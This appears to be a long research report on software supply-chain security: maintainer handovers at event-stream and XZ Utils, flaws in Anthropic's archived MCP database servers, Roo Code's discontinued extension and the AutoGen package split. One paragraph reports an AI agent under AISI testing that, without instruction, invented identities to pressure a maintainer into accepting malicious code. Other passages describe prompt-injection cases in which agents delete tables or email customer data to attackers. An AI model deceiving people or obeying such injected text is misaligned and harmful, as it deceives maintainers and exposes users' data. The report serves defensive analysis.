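A second reviewer at event-stream would have had a fair chance of slowing the attack. The change of 9 September made a package with millions of downloads depend on flatmap-stream, a new package from an unknown author. A reviewer could have asked right9ctrl to write the function inside event-stream, or at least to pin the dependency to an exact version. The hidden code did not exist until October, so the reviewer could not have found it when reviewing the change.

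At XZ Utils, a reviewer would have needed to do more than read proposed changes, because the disguised test files were binary and the project had long stored such files, with good reason. Freund noticed afterwards that no test in version 5.6.0 used them, which a patient reviewer might have spotted. The surest check would have been to rebuild the release archive from the repository, compare the two, and explain every difference, but few people did this.

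XZ Utils did have a second person, Collin, to review Jia Tan's changes, but an exhausted reviewer who trusts the author offers little protection. Four days after the release of 5.6.0, a single wrong character in another of Jia Tan's changes switched off Landlock, a Linux feature that limits what a program can access. The project's records list Collin as the committer. Cox thinks Collin probably missed the error, although Jia Tan could have forged the entry.

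If Collin had kept building the archives himself, this attack would have failed, even with Jia Tan free to merge code. A maintainer who needs help can therefore let a volunteer merge changes for a long time before sharing release rights. This limits what one person can do alone, although the maintainer has to spend some time on each release and a patient attacker could look for another route.

### How a higher bus factor can reduce security

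The usual advice to a project with one maintainer is to add a second. A second maintainer makes it less likely that a flaw will go unfixed because nobody can publish a fix, but also gives one more person the access needed to publish malware.

Some invented numbers show how the two risks move. Suppose that each maintainer has a 30% chance of leaving within five years. Someone the project knows well has a 1% chance of being hostile, and a stranger who volunteers has a 10% chance. If people act independently, the risks are:

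| Who can publish a release | Chance that nobody can publish a fix | Chance that an attacker can publish malware |
|---|---|---|
| One known person | 30% | 1% |
| Either of two known people | 9% | 2% |
| Either a known person or a stranger | 9% | 11% |
| Any two together, from two known people and a stranger | 22% | 0.2% |

Adding a stranger as a co-maintainer protects the project against a maintainer leaving as well as adding a trusted colleague would, but it makes the risk of an attack eleven times as high as with one maintainer.

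Ten per cent is surely too high for the average volunteer, but attackers have good reason to choose projects with many users and one tired maintainer. Przymus and Durieux think XZ Utils appealed to its attacker partly because it had a single developer and a small community. The balance also depends on what the software can access. A malicious release of an agent framework could immediately steal the credentials of everyone who installs it, whereas an unfixed flaw harms only the users someone attacks.

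Requiring two people to approve each release looks best in the table, but it needs three maintainers, and most projects struggle to keep one. It also works only if the second person checks what users will actually download and the two approvers are different people. The attacker at XZ Utils probably ran several accounts.

The other obvious defense is to vet new contributors, but this is difficult to do well. Przymus and Durieux list signs that look suspicious in hindsight, such as a sudden change in expertise or an unusual amount of time spent on the project, but enthusiastic, skilled contributors show the same signs. A maintainer who treats every generous newcomer as a suspect will drive most of them away and continue to work alone.

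### Did openness save XZ Utils?

Some defenders of open source are partly right that the backdoor came to light because anyone could inspect the code. Once Freund was suspicious, he could examine the library, compare the archive with the repository and name the changes responsible. Another engineer, Florian Weimer, isolated the injected code, and Freund's follow-up message thanked the many others who had helped. With a closed product, Freund might have been able to do little more than report slow logins to the vendor.

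The malicious XZ Utils archives were public for almost five weeks, but nobody found the backdoor by reading them. Freund became suspicious when he noticed a half-second delay, which a more careful attacker could have avoided, and he was curious enough to investigate. Schneier on Security's *XZ Utils Backdoor* calls the discovery pretty much accidental and says it came weeks before the code would have entered Debian and Red Hat Linux. The first clue in the event-stream attack was also a mistake in the attacker's code.

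The XZ Utils backdoor had not spread beyond pre-release systems, because distributions test new packages in development versions before they reach most servers. SSH loaded liblzma through systemd, a Linux component. On 5 March, for unrelated reasons, systemd's developers merged a change that would apparently have defeated the attack once distributions adopted it. Cox cites speculation that this change made the attacker hurry.

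The open development process also helped the attacker. Anyone could read on the mailing list that Collin was overworked and unwell, and offer to help him. Openness made the investigation and clean-up much faster, but the evidence that it leads to timely detection is weak. We know only about the attacks that somebody noticed, so these two cases cannot show how often such attacks succeed.

Agent frameworks would have fewer of these advantages. When users install a framework straight from npm or PyPI, no distribution holds back new versions. An extra half-second would also be very hard to notice in a program that already waits several seconds for a model to reply.

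### What maintainers and distributions changed

Debian returned to an older version of XZ Utils on 28 March 2024, then stopped building packages while it rebuilt its build machines. Arch Linux switched to building XZ Utils from the repository, and the operating system Haiku switched to repository snapshots. These two switches prevent attacks that rely on code found only in the release archives, but they would not stop an attacker who put all of the malicious code in the repository.

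GitHub suspended both Collin's and Jia Tan's accounts, then restored Collin's on 2 April. Collin could still take the project back because he had never given Jia Tan access to the main website or the project's own code server. Jia Tan controlled only what was on GitHub. If Collin had moved everything there, recovery would have depended on whom GitHub decided to trust. He moved the project back to its old addresses, reviewed almost three years of commits, and published clean releases on 29 May.

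XZ Utils is now more active than it was before Jia Tan arrived, according to Przymus and Durieux. The project gained a second maintainer who had long contributed to it and to the Linux distribution Gentoo, so it didn't have to rely on a stranger. In January 2025, Collin opened an account for donations. This help came only after a near-disaster, and most neglected projects can't expect the same attention.

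Other projects reduced their exposure. The systemd developers continued to remove dependencies, and the OpenSSH project looked for ways to make the distributions' modifications unnecessary. Programmers also wrote new tools to scan Linux packages for similar backdoors. These responses were mostly technical. *Beneath the Mask* (2025) observes that nobody had yet tried to automatically detect behaviour like Jia Tan's in other projects, even though much of it had left public traces.

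### Later attempts

Soon after Freund's disclosure, the OpenJS Foundation, which hosts JavaScript projects, described a similar attempt that failed. Ginn and Arasaratnam report in *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert* that the foundation received a series of similar emails under different names. The senders demanded urgent action on critical vulnerabilities without giving details, and asked to become maintainers of a popular project to which they had contributed little. The foundation gave them no access. Its staff recognised the same pattern at two JavaScript projects outside the foundation and warned the projects' leaders and the US government's cybersecurity agency.

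Ginn and Arasaratnam do not establish who sent the emails or whether they belonged to one campaign. These attempts were much cruder than the one at XZ Utils, so they are weak evidence of whether a foundation would have stopped Jia Tan. Still, a council can share the unpleasant work of refusing people, which Collin had to do alone. In their alert, Ginn and Arasaratnam advise projects to limit who can publish on npm, have a second developer review even a maintainer's changes, and check periodically whether anyone has met the people with access. They concede that good security practices will not stop a persistent attacker of this kind.

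Jia Tan's approach took more than two years of skilled work, but AI could greatly reduce the work in parts of it. In July 2026, an AI agent that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing invented several identities and used them to press a real maintainer to accept malicious code, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). The testers had given it internet access and switched off some safety filters, but nobody had told it to deceive people. The attempt failed after an outsider, Sinan Can Demir, warned the maintainer, SC Media (2026) reports. The agent tried to get one change accepted and did not ask for release rights, but it applied pressure through false accounts, the tactic in the XZ Utils attack that best exploited Collin's exhaustion.

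Other attackers steal access from active maintainers rather than getting it through a handover. In September 2026, *Be alert* (Harvey, 2026) warned of a campaign against members of the Rust programming language project and owners of popular Rust packages. The attackers arrange a video call about a job or contract, then persuade the developer to install a supposedly missing audio component or run a command. Careful vetting of new maintainers does not prevent this, because the stolen account belongs to someone the project already trusts.

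## Known flaws in Anthropic's archived database servers

The overstretched maintainers of event-stream and XZ Utils each gave a stranger the right to publish new versions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, avoided that risk in May 2025 when it archived its sample database connectors without passing them to anyone. But people kept installing the connectors, and researchers have since disclosed flaws in them.

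### Sample code that anyone could install

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. A developer writes an MCP server, a small program that offers tools such as "run this database query". Any agent that supports the standard can show those tools to its model and carry out the calls the model makes. A server typically runs with the user's own credentials and access to their files. Anthropic introduced MCP in late 2024 and later handed it to a foundation. MCP's public registry listed 21,643 servers in August 2026, according to *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026).

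Anthropic also published reference servers, sample code that showed developers how to write their own. A December 2024 copy of the project's front page, in Ecosyste.ms' *Model Context Protocol Servers*, lists 19. One connected an agent to PostgreSQL (Postgres), a database that many companies run, and another to SQLite, which keeps a whole database in one file. With either, a user could ask for last month's ten largest customers, and the agent would write the query in SQL, the standard database language, and send it through the server. Anthropic put both on package registries as ready-to-run programs, so people could use them without reading the code.

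### The Postgres server's read-only limit

Anthropic described the Postgres server as read-only. The server ran each query inside a read-only transaction, in which Postgres blocks all changes until the transaction ends. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) showed that a query could end the transaction, because the server accepted several commands in one string. An attacker could have the agent send COMMIT, which closes the transaction, followed by a command to delete every table. In Datadog's example, the attacker is a customer who types the request into a company's chatbot.

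Giving the server a read-only database account would prevent the deletion, and Datadog recommends this in any case. It doesn't fully fix the flaw, because the server reuses one connection for many requests. An attacker could still change a setting on that connection, such as the time limit for queries, and make other users' requests fail. The full fix, which took only a few lines of code, sends each query in a form that allows a single command and discards the connection afterwards.

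A researcher first reported the flaw on 27 November 2024, eight days after the first release, through HackerOne, a service for private vulnerability reports. Anthropic published version 0.6.2 a week later with the flaw still in it, and Ecosyste.ms lists no later release. Datadog's engineers, unaware of the earlier report, sent their own with a patch on 1 April 2025. On 9 April they offered the patch to Zed Industries, which maintained a fork, and Zed released a fixed version the same day. Anthropic merged the fix into the official code on 29 May, six months after the first report, and archived the server the same day. It never published the fixed version.

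### From a stored ticket to a misled agent

Trend Micro's *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent* describes a SQL injection flaw in the SQLite server. In a SQL injection, text that should only be stored as data becomes part of a command. Trend Micro, a security company, illustrates the danger with a firm whose agent handles customer support tickets:

1. An attacker submits a ticket through the firm's web form, with a fragment of SQL in the message.
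2. The SQLite server runs the resulting command as it stands. The fragment ends the attacker's ticket early and creates another, already marked "open", that contains instructions for an AI model.
3. The firm checks "pending" tickets for such instructions but trusts "open" ones, so nobody checks the new ticket.
4. A support engineer's agent later reads the open tickets, follows the instructions and emails a file of customer data to the attacker.

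Trend Micro constructed this example and reports no real victims. The attacker could have put the same instructions in an ordinary ticket, so the injection mattered only because it got them past the check.

This flaw is also more debatable than the one in the Postgres server, where a stated limit failed. The SQLite server has a tool for changing the database, and anyone who can call it directly doesn't need an injection. Trend Micro's own researchers, Oliveira and Fiser, later took a similar view in *Hunt Them All*, a sweep of 19,000 MCP repositories. They set aside some reported SQL injections because the server already allowed the same changes elsewhere. Still, the SQLite tool accepts only one string containing the whole command, so a developer who wanted to store a customer's message couldn't use the standard defence of passing it separately from the SQL.

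Trend Micro reported the flaw to Anthropic on 11 June 2025, 13 days after the code was archived. Anthropic replied that the flaw was "out of scope" because the code was an archived demonstration, and it did not plan a patch.

Anthropic's project had already turned down one security fix for this server. In *Fix* (2025), an outside contributor, eilonc-dev, pointed out on 9 April that the tool for changing data also accepted commands it was never meant to run, such as those that delete tables. A project member labelled the proposal a bug, then closed it on 29 May because the server was moving to the archive to reduce maintenance work. The proposed check looked only at how a command began, so it would not have stopped Trend Micro's attack, which starts with an ordinary instruction to add a ticket.

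### Downloads since the archiving

In August 2025, Datadog counted about 21,000 weekly downloads of the Postgres package from npm and another 1,000 of a version for Docker, a system for running programs in containers. Monthly npm downloads then grew from 100,059 in November 2025 to 312,391 about five months later, according to Pauly's *Why is Anthropic's archived Postgres MCP server still getting 312k installs*. Pauly sells a competing product, but *@modelcontextprotocol/server-postgres*, a page from the security company Socket, showed a similar rate in April 2026. The SQLite figure below comes from *mcp-server-sqlite*, a page on DepScope, a small automated rating site.

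| | Postgres server | SQLite server |
|---|---|---|
| Registry | npm | PyPI |
| Last version | 0.6.2 (December 2024) | 2025.4.25 (April 2025) |
| Status in the registry | Deprecated since July 2025 | Archived |
| Fix in the official source code | Merged on 29 May 2025 | None |
| Fixed version under the official name | None | None |
| Weekly downloads, April 2026 | 61,057 | 8,890 |

These download counts don't measure the number of users, because automated build systems download the same package repeatedly. Pauly also acknowledges that many installs are demos or experiments on harmless data, and MCP as a whole was growing quickly. But old installations alone can't easily explain why downloads tripled after the deprecation, so some people were probably adopting the server for the first time.

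They had understandable reasons. The package has an official name, works immediately and, according to Pauly, was the first suggestion from both Google and ChatGPT. Scrimba's 2026 guide *Best MCP Servers for Developers* warns that many lists of top servers still recommend ones that Anthropic archived in 2025. Yaw Labs, which makes another alternative, notes on Socket's *@yawlabs/postgres-mcp* page that Anthropic has not released a successor.

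### What copies inherit

Trend Micro says that developers had forked the SQLite server more than 5,000 times before Anthropic archived it, and concludes that the flawed code is now in thousands of agents. The fork count can't support that conclusion, and nobody knows how many working agents contain the SQLite code. A GitHub fork copies a whole repository, and this one held all the reference servers, so the total would include someone who wanted only the Slack connector. Many developers also fork a project just to propose a change.

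Copying is common among MCP servers. *Evaluating Tool Cloning in Agentic-AI Ecosystems* (Kim, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared the code of 7,508 MCP repositories and manually checked a sample of pairs. Among highly similar pairs, 60% were true clones by one measure of similarity and 85% by another. These rates apply only to pairs that already looked alike, not to all servers. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) classed more than half of the projects it found as placeholders, forks or abandoned work.

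A fix to the original reaches a copy only if the copy's owner adds it. Some owners have fixed their copies themselves, including Zed and the developer of *SQLite MCP Server (Upgraded)*, who added tests in September 2025 to show that the inherited injection flaw was gone. Users of other copies may not know where their code came from, and some could not find out. Kraishan found 2,548 servers in the registry, about 12% of the total, whose listed repository was no longer at the given address. People who installed one of those servers have no page where they can read a warning or report a flaw.

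Switching to a maintained server does not guarantee safe code either. SQL injection was the most common type among the 93 exploitable flaws that Oliveira and Fiser confirmed. Kraishan found in a scan that recent maintenance was at best a weak predictor of a server's security. But such a scan looks for weaknesses at one moment and does not measure what happens after someone reports one.

### Was the label enough?

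Anthropic has a reasonable defence. The archived repository carries a notice, reproduced by the directory Glama, that states in capitals that the servers come with no security guarantees, and adds that they will receive no fixes. The front page of the main collection describes the servers as educational examples, "not as production-ready solutions". Trend Micro agrees that Anthropic clearly advertised the SQLite server as a reference, and Pauly, despite selling a competing product, thinks Anthropic was right to treat the Postgres server as a demonstration. A company that had to maintain every free example indefinitely would probably publish fewer of them.

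The label was weaker when many people first installed the servers. In December 2024, the front page described them as reference implementations but had no warning about production use. It did warn that community servers were untested and that people used them at their own risk, so a reader comparing the two lists could reasonably have thought Anthropic's servers were safer. In April 2026, Model Context Protocol's front page still included a sample configuration that installs the Postgres server, although the same page lists that server as archived.

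The reference label did not rule out security fixes for Anthropic's Git server, which lets agents work with code repositories and comes under the same warning. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) lists three critical CVEs for that server and describes how Anthropic fixed two of them in a December 2025 release. The Git server was still in the maintained collection, while the database servers were not. That difference explains Anthropic's answer on the SQLite flaw, which Trend Micro reported after the archiving. It does not explain the Postgres case, where the first report arrived six months before the archiving and the researchers later supplied a working patch.

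A Postgres server for agents maintained by AWS, Amazon's cloud division, had a comparable flaw. Attackers could bypass its read-only check and, on some database servers, run operating system commands. AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) lists 1.1.7 as the first version without the flaw. Neither Datadog nor Trend Micro gives a CVE number for the flaws in Anthropic's servers, which may be why DepScope listed no known vulnerabilities for the SQLite package in April 2026 and rated it "safe to use".

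### What a registry user sees, and what more would have cost

Someone who installs the Postgres server with a command from a tutorial does not see the notice on GitHub, and the npm package does not link to it. In May 2026 wei, the developer of a security scanner, told the maintainers that the Postgres package and five others had no repository link in their published details.

The official Model Context Protocol documentation says the archived servers are for historical reference only. For servers still in use, it recommends checking the npm or PyPI page for the current version and updating when a security fix appears. Neither this check nor version lag reveals the flaw in the Postgres server, because 0.6.2 is still the newest version.

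Anthropic marked the package as deprecated on npm, which shows a notice during installation. But agents often start their MCP servers in the background from a configuration file, so the user may never see it. Even people who studied the package seem to have missed it. Pauly writes that nothing on the npm page says "archived", and wei asked the maintainers to deprecate the packages ten months after the date Datadog gives for the deprecation. The SQLite package has a clearer banner at the top of its PyPI page, *A simple SQLite MCP server*, which states that the maintainers have archived the project. The page does not mention the injection flaw and still gives installation instructions.

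Anthropic could have published a final patched release of the Postgres server with very little effort. The server's developers had already merged the fix, and the people with release rights were still around. Zed had shipped the same patch within a day. Anthropic may have worried that a new version would suggest continued support, but it could have stated in the release that it was the last.

The SQLite server would have needed more work. Trend Micro's suggested repair lets developers pass a customer's text separately from the command, but it protects only those who rewrite their own software to do so. A specific warning was the realistic minimum for that server. For the Postgres server, a deprecation message, which takes one command to post on npm, could have named the flaw and pointed to Zed's fork.

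The growth in downloads after July 2025 suggests that a general deprecation notice deters few people. A patched final version would have protected anyone who installed the Postgres server afterwards, including those who never read the notice.

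## Roo Code after its company stopped supporting it

Roo Code was a finished product, unlike the database servers that Anthropic had described as samples. It is an open-source coding agent that runs inside Visual Studio Code (VS Code), a popular code editor. A developer types a request such as "fix the failing test", and the agent reads the project's files, edits them and runs commands in a terminal. By default it asks permission for each action, but users can turn on auto-approval to let it work unattended. The extension had passed three million downloads by April 2026, when its company announced that it would end support within a month.

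### Twenty-five days' notice

Roo Code (2026) announced on 20 April that it would support the extension until 15 May. On that day it would close two online services, Roo Code Cloud and Roo Code Router, refund unused balances and archive the extension's repository. The company said it no longer saw code editors as the future of programming. The news site Digital Today describes the company's new product, Roomote, as a cloud agent that connects to services such as Slack and GitHub, carries out a whole task and returns the changes for a developer to review.

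The announcement recommended Cline, the open-source agent from which Roo Code was developed. A banner on Roo Code's documentation later also recommended Zoo Code, a fork started by Roo Code's users. Kilo, whose competing agent also began as a fork of Roo Code, published a migration guide within days. The guide is useful on technical details, but it wrongly states that Roo Code had recommended no replacement. It also refers to three million developers who need a new agent, but that was the number of downloads, and probably far fewer people still used the extension.

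Roo Code's support ended 25 days after the announcement. That was enough time for users to switch, since Kilo estimates that moving takes 15 to 30 minutes, but it was short for responding to vulnerabilities. If a researcher had reported a flaw on the day of the announcement, support would have ended 20 days before CERT/CC's 45-day disclosure deadline and 65 days before the end of a 90-day embargo.

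### The fixes of 2025

Until then, users had good reason to trust the company to act on security reports. In the summer of 2025, it fixed at least eight vulnerabilities in four releases.

| Version | Release date | What an attacker could do before the fix | Public vulnerability record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.20.3 | 14 June 2025 | Run commands by changing the agent's list of MCP servers; search files outside the project | 27 June |
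| 3.22.6 | 2 July 2025 | Run commands by changing VS Code's settings | 7 July |
| 3.26.0 | 26 August 2025 | Run commands through a workspace file, through shell syntax that the approval check misread, or through a package installation that needed no approval | 5–6 September |
| 3.26.7 | 3–5 September 2025 | Take over the project's release process; run unapproved commands in the zsh shell | 5 September and 21 November |

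In every case the fix came out before the vulnerability record or at about the same time, so publication posed little risk to people who updated promptly. For the zsh flaw, the company waited about 11 weeks before publishing the details. The records do not include the dates when researchers reported the flaws, so they do not show how long the company took to write a fix.

The most serious flaw was in an automated job on GitHub, not in the agent itself. OSV's *CVE-2025-58371* (2025), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, rates it 9.9 out of 10. The job handled text from incoming pull requests (proposed changes) without checking it, and had access to the project's secrets. A stranger could have submitted a pull request with specially written text, run commands on GitHub's machine and published a malicious release, without first earning anyone's trust as Jia Tan did at XZ Utils.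 Archiving the repository improved security in this respect, because an archived repository accepts no pull requests.

Most of the other flaws affected only users who had turned on auto-approval, and exploiting them required prompt injection or another way to instruct the model. Three worked in almost the same way. VS Code and Roo Code both read configuration files from the project folder, and some of those files specify programs to run. If the agent could write files without asking, an attacker could trick it into putting a command in one of those files.

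The company dealt with these one location at a time. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-53098* (2025), version 3.20.3 added a separate approval for changes to Roo Code's own configuration. Roo Code (2025) extended the protection to VS Code's settings folder in 3.22.6. Neither change covered a type of workspace file stored elsewhere, which OSV's *CVE-2025-58372* (2025) lists as fixed in 3.26.0. This kind of defence needs somebody to keep adding locations whenever researchers find one that the developers missed or VS Code introduces a new one.

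One person did much of this security work. An account named mrubens, apparently belonging to co-founder and chief executive Matt Rubens, published the advisory for 3.22.6. Roo Code (2025) credits the same account with protecting configuration files in 3.20.3, and NewReleases' *github RooCodeInc/Roo-Code v3.26.0* (2025) credits it with four security changes in that release. The company employed other developers, but the extension also lost Rubens when he decided to move to Roomote.

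The record for early 2026 is less clear. Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2026-30307* describes a critical flaw, rated 9.8, in the check that decides which commands can run without approval. An attacker could hide a second command inside one that looked harmless. The entry lists affected versions up to 3.46.1 but no fix. Version 3.26.0 had already changed how the check handled such hidden commands, so either that fix was incomplete or the entry is inaccurate. The entry also calls the product "Syntx" at one point, so part of it may come from a report on different software.

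### Five reports after the archiving

Five new CVEs for Roo Code versions up to 3.51.1 appeared on 27 and 28 August 2026, about 15 weeks after it was archived. *CVE-2026-81833* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), describes a code injection flaw in the feature that indexes a project so the agent can search it. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-81835* (2026) describes another in how Roo Code trusts MCP servers.

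A third flaw, described in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-81834* (2026), involves README files, the introductory pages that most projects include. The fourth, *CVE-2026-81836* (2026), exposes sensitive information during login because the extension sends it unencrypted. The last, *CVE-2026-81837* (2026), is a path flaw in the tool that applies edits, similar to the attachment flaw in the invoice example.

All five flaws are rated low severity under version 4 of CVSS, the standard scale from 0 to 10. CVE-2026-81833 and CVE-2026-81835 each score 2.0 under version 4 and 5.5, or medium, under version 3. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-81835* (2026), however, gives that flaw 5.1 under version 4. The two version 4 scores probably differ because that version allows a lower score when the only known exploit is a demonstration.

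The company replied to the researcher that the flaws all concerned "a project we no longer support", that it had archived the repository a while ago, and that it didn't encourage anyone to use the extension. No fix followed, and on 27 November, three months after publication, OffSeq still listed no fixed version of Roo Code for CVE-2026-81835 and expected none. OffSeq had no evidence of attacks using that flaw, though exploits for all five flaws are public.

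The low ratings are somewhat reassuring, but they are less reliable than those from 2025, when the developers confirmed each flaw, described its effect and fixed it. This time the developers declined to look at the reports, so it isn't clear that anyone who knew the code had checked them. CVE-2026-81835, for example, places the flaw in a file called malicious_mcp_server.py. That file is almost certainly the researcher's own demonstration, since it is in Python and the source files named for the other flaws are in TypeScript. A maintainer might have classed the report as ordinary prompt injection.

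The score for CVE-2026-81835 could also be too low. Several of the 2025 flaws scored 8.1 because an attacker who ran commands could do anything the user could. The score for CVE-2026-81835 is based on only a limited effect on the user's data, although the CVE describes code injection in an agent with the same access to the terminal. Anyone who needs to know how serious these flaws are would now have to work it out from the published exploits.

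### Forks that share the code

Roo Code's licence lets anyone copy and repair it, so fixes could continue after official support ended. Its two main forks differ in how much of the old code they kept.

Kilo had rebuilt its VS Code extension on the code of another agent, OpenCode, and released the new version on 2 April 2026. This version is less likely to contain Roo Code's flaws. CVE-2026-81833, for instance, is in the indexing feature, which Kilo had not yet carried over when it wrote its migration guide. Kilo's older 5.x version still used code derived from Roo Code, including the indexing, and its agent for JetBrains editors did too when the guide was written. The guide advised users who preferred the old features to install 5.x and turn off automatic updates. Anyone who did so would not automatically get any security fix Kilo released for 5.x.

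Zoo Code is a much closer copy of Roo Code. Former contributors to Roo Code maintain it, according to SourcePulse's *Zoo-Code by Zoo-Code-Org*, and its first independent release was version 3.54.1. It probably started with most of the same flaws, but the version number suggests that the code had changed since 3.51.1, the last version in the August records, so some of them may already have gone.

It is unclear whether Zoo Code or the older Kilo version contains the five flaws or has fixed them. The CVE records list only Roo Code as affected, so a search for Zoo Code would not find them, even if the vulnerable code is identical. Both the forks' maintainers and attackers can use the public exploits to test for the flaws. Cline may also share some of the code, since Roo Code descended from it and, according to the shutdown announcement, Cline has adopted much of what Roo Code built.

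Switching also carries a small risk. Kilo warns that an exported Roo Code settings file can contain the user's API keys, the credentials for paid model services, in plain text. Users who export their settings should store the file securely and replace any keys it exposes.

### Users who never read the announcement

Roo Code's final release was still available for free in VS Code's public extension marketplace in November 2026, according to Kilo's comparison page. The listing includes a shutdown notice, which new users may see before installing, but people who already installed the extension have little reason to revisit the listing.

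People who got their models through Roo Code Router would have noticed the shutdown, because their agent stopped working on 15 May. Those who used their own key with a model provider could keep running the agent with the same access to files and the terminal and the same auto-approval settings, but there was no longer a company to fix its flaws.

The announcement was good for users who did read it, because it gave an exact date, offered refunds and recommended a specific replacement. It was also clearer than the status of Anthropic's archived servers, which GitHub and npm showed differently. Miller and colleagues found that notices like this also seem to speed up the removal of abandoned software.

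The company did not tell users in the announcement to uninstall the extension or warn them that new vulnerabilities would stay unfixed. It stated its position much more plainly in its reply to the researcher, which few ordinary users will see. The documentation page has a shutdown banner, but the text below it still says "Roo works best the more you trust it" and encourages readers to turn on auto-approval, the setting that most of the 2025 flaws depended on.

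The company reasonably refused to fix five flaws rated low in severity in a free product it had discontinued. Each fix would have taken developers away from Roomote, and one new release might have led users to expect more. However, the company made no exception for serious flaws in its reply. If somebody finds one that lets a web page take over a developer's machine, the company will presumably give the same answer. It could have promised to fix only critical flaws in the extension for another six months or a year.

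The company could also have given Zoo Code's maintainers the original marketplace listing, but naming the fork and letting users decide whether to install it was more cautious. Transferring the listing would have delivered the maintainers' fixes automatically to existing users, including those who never read a notice. It would also have carried the risk of a handover like event-stream's, though the risk was smaller because the maintainers were former contributors, not strangers.

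A better solution would have been a final update under the original name that showed the shutdown notice in the editor and turned off auto-approval. The company's announcement mentioned no such plan. VS Code normally installs extension updates automatically, so the update would have reached most people who still had Roo Code. It would not have fixed any flaws, and some users would have turned auto-approval back on, but they would have known that nobody was fixing the extension any more.

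## AutoGen's split and the dispute over its package names

Roo Code's company controlled both the code and the marketplace listing until the end. When the team behind AutoGen, another popular open-source agent framework, split in late 2024, Microsoft kept the original repository, but the group that left kept the package names under which most users installed the software.

AutoGen is a Python framework for building applications in which several agents work on a task by sending one another messages. In an example from AG2, the project started by the group that left AutoGen, a user asks for a chart of Nvidia's and Tesla's share prices. One agent writes a program to draw the chart, and another runs it directly on the user's computer, not in a container. A faulty or malicious release of the framework would have the same access to the computer as that program.

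### Who the maintainers were

Saplin, a programmer who had contributed to AutoGen from outside Microsoft, dates the fork to September 2024 in *Microsoft Autogen Has Split in 2... Wait 3... No, 4 Parts*. On 11 November, the fork's leaders, Chi Wang and Qingyun Wu, announced that they were "evolving AutoGen into AG2" under a new GitHub organisation.

AG2 says that Wu, of Penn State University, and Wang, then at Microsoft Research, developed AutoGen with academic and industry collaborators. AG2 describes itself as the community's continuation of AutoGen, led by the original creators.

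Microsoft staff rejected this description. In a reply to Wu and Wang, Microsoft's *Clarification Regarding AutoGen Forks* credits hundreds of contributors and says that more than 20 Microsoft people had spent some or all of their time on AutoGen over the previous year. Two employees also replied to Saplin's article. Marc Sweet, an architect of AutoGen's new version, called AG2 an unrelated fork by a former employee. Gagan Bansal, second author of the original AutoGen paper, wrote that only one full-time employee had left the team and that AG2 came from some of the creators. Saplin replied that outsiders had made a significant portion, perhaps most, of the changes.

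These accounts are mostly consistent. Wang and Wu did help create AutoGen, and most of the Microsoft team stayed. Bansal's preferred wording, that part of the team split off, is probably the fairest. But who could publish AutoGen depended on who had administrator access to a few package names on PyPI, not on either side's claim to have built it.

### How the names changed hands

Until the fork, users installed AutoGen from PyPI as pyautogen. The last version built from Microsoft's repository was 0.2.35, with release notes in *pypi pyautogen 0.2.35*. The fork released the next version, 0.3.0, and *pypi pyautogen 0.3.1* lists its further changes in early October 2024.

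Microsoft published its own next version, 0.2.36, on 2 October under a new name, autogen-agentchat. Microsoft's *AutoGen* said the change was to prepare for splitting the software into several packages, and called autogen-agentchat the official package.

On 13 November AG2 released version 0.3.2 and told users they could install it as ag2, autogen or pyautogen. The next day Microsoft said in *Clearing Up AutoGen Fork Confusion* that "admin access to pyautogen is currently blocked for us" and that the current version of that package had no connection with its project. Many of Microsoft's team members had also lost permission to read or post on AutoGen's original Discord server, where users went for help. Microsoft did not say in the statement who had blocked them.

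AG2 kept publishing as pyautogen for months. In April 2025 its ag2 package was still an "alias package for pyautogen", a small file that made the installer fetch pyautogen. AG2 therefore needed the disputed name even for users who had chosen AG2. By version 0.9.2, in June, AG2 had reversed this, so that installing autogen fetched ag2.

On 15 July 2025, Microsoft published pyautogen 0.10.0. Microsoft states in *pyautogen*, "We have regained admin access to this package", but does not explain how. The new version has no framework code of its own, and its build file from AutoGen contains only an instruction to install autogen-agentchat 0.6.4 or later. AG2 seems to have accepted the loss, since its later installation instructions mention only ag2 and autogen.

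Old copies of the registry page still show pyautogen as AG2's package, with 0.9 as the latest version. They were accurate before July 2025. The more recent release histories give this picture:

| Package name | Publisher | Latest version | What a user gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| pyautogen | Microsoft | 0.10.0 (15 July 2025) | A pointer to autogen-agentchat |
| autogen-agentchat | Microsoft | 0.7.5 (30 September 2025), as of May 2026 | Microsoft's rewritten AutoGen |
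| autogen | AG2 | 0.14.1 (30 June 2026) | AG2's version of the original framework |
| ag2 | AG2 | 1.3.4 (22 November 2026) | AG2's own rewritten framework |

In May 2026, *AutoGen Developers*, the PyPI page for Microsoft's publishing account, listed pyautogen among the account's projects. The page does not show whether anyone from AG2 can also still publish to pyautogen.

PyPI now offers better evidence of where a release came from. The PyPI page for AG2's autogen 0.14.1 includes a signed record that links the files to the automated GitHub job that built them. AG2 uploaded pyautogen 0.9 without such a record. If both sides had published these records in 2024, anyone who checked them would have seen the package change repositories.

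### One command at three dates

When a developer runs "pip install pyautogen" on a new machine without specifying a version, pip installs the newest release, so the code they get depends on the date they run the command.

| Date | Version installed | Whose code it is |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | The 0.2 series | Microsoft's repository |
| May 2025 | 0.9 | AG2 |
| October 2025 | 0.10.0, which fetches autogen-agentchat 0.7.5 | Microsoft's rewritten version |

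The developer might easily have missed the first change, because AG2 had started from AutoGen 0.2 and kept its commands. In late 2024, Saplin described the two as almost identical. The second change would probably have broken the developer's program, because Microsoft's rewritten version was incompatible with the old one. That would have been annoying, but the developer would at least have noticed the change.

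The silent change was the greater security risk because it resembled the handover at event-stream, and an installer would have handled a hostile fork in the same way. Unlike event-stream's new maintainer, however, AG2's leaders were established AutoGen developers who announced what they were doing, and there is no sign that they published anything malicious.

Many people were exposed to the change. In April 2025, ecosyste.ms' *pypi.org "autogen" keyword* showed about 690,000 monthly downloads of pyautogen, which then belonged to AG2, against 236,000 of Microsoft's autogen-agentchat. Thirty-seven other packages depended on pyautogen. The figures do not distinguish users who wanted AG2 from those who thought they were installing Microsoft's software.

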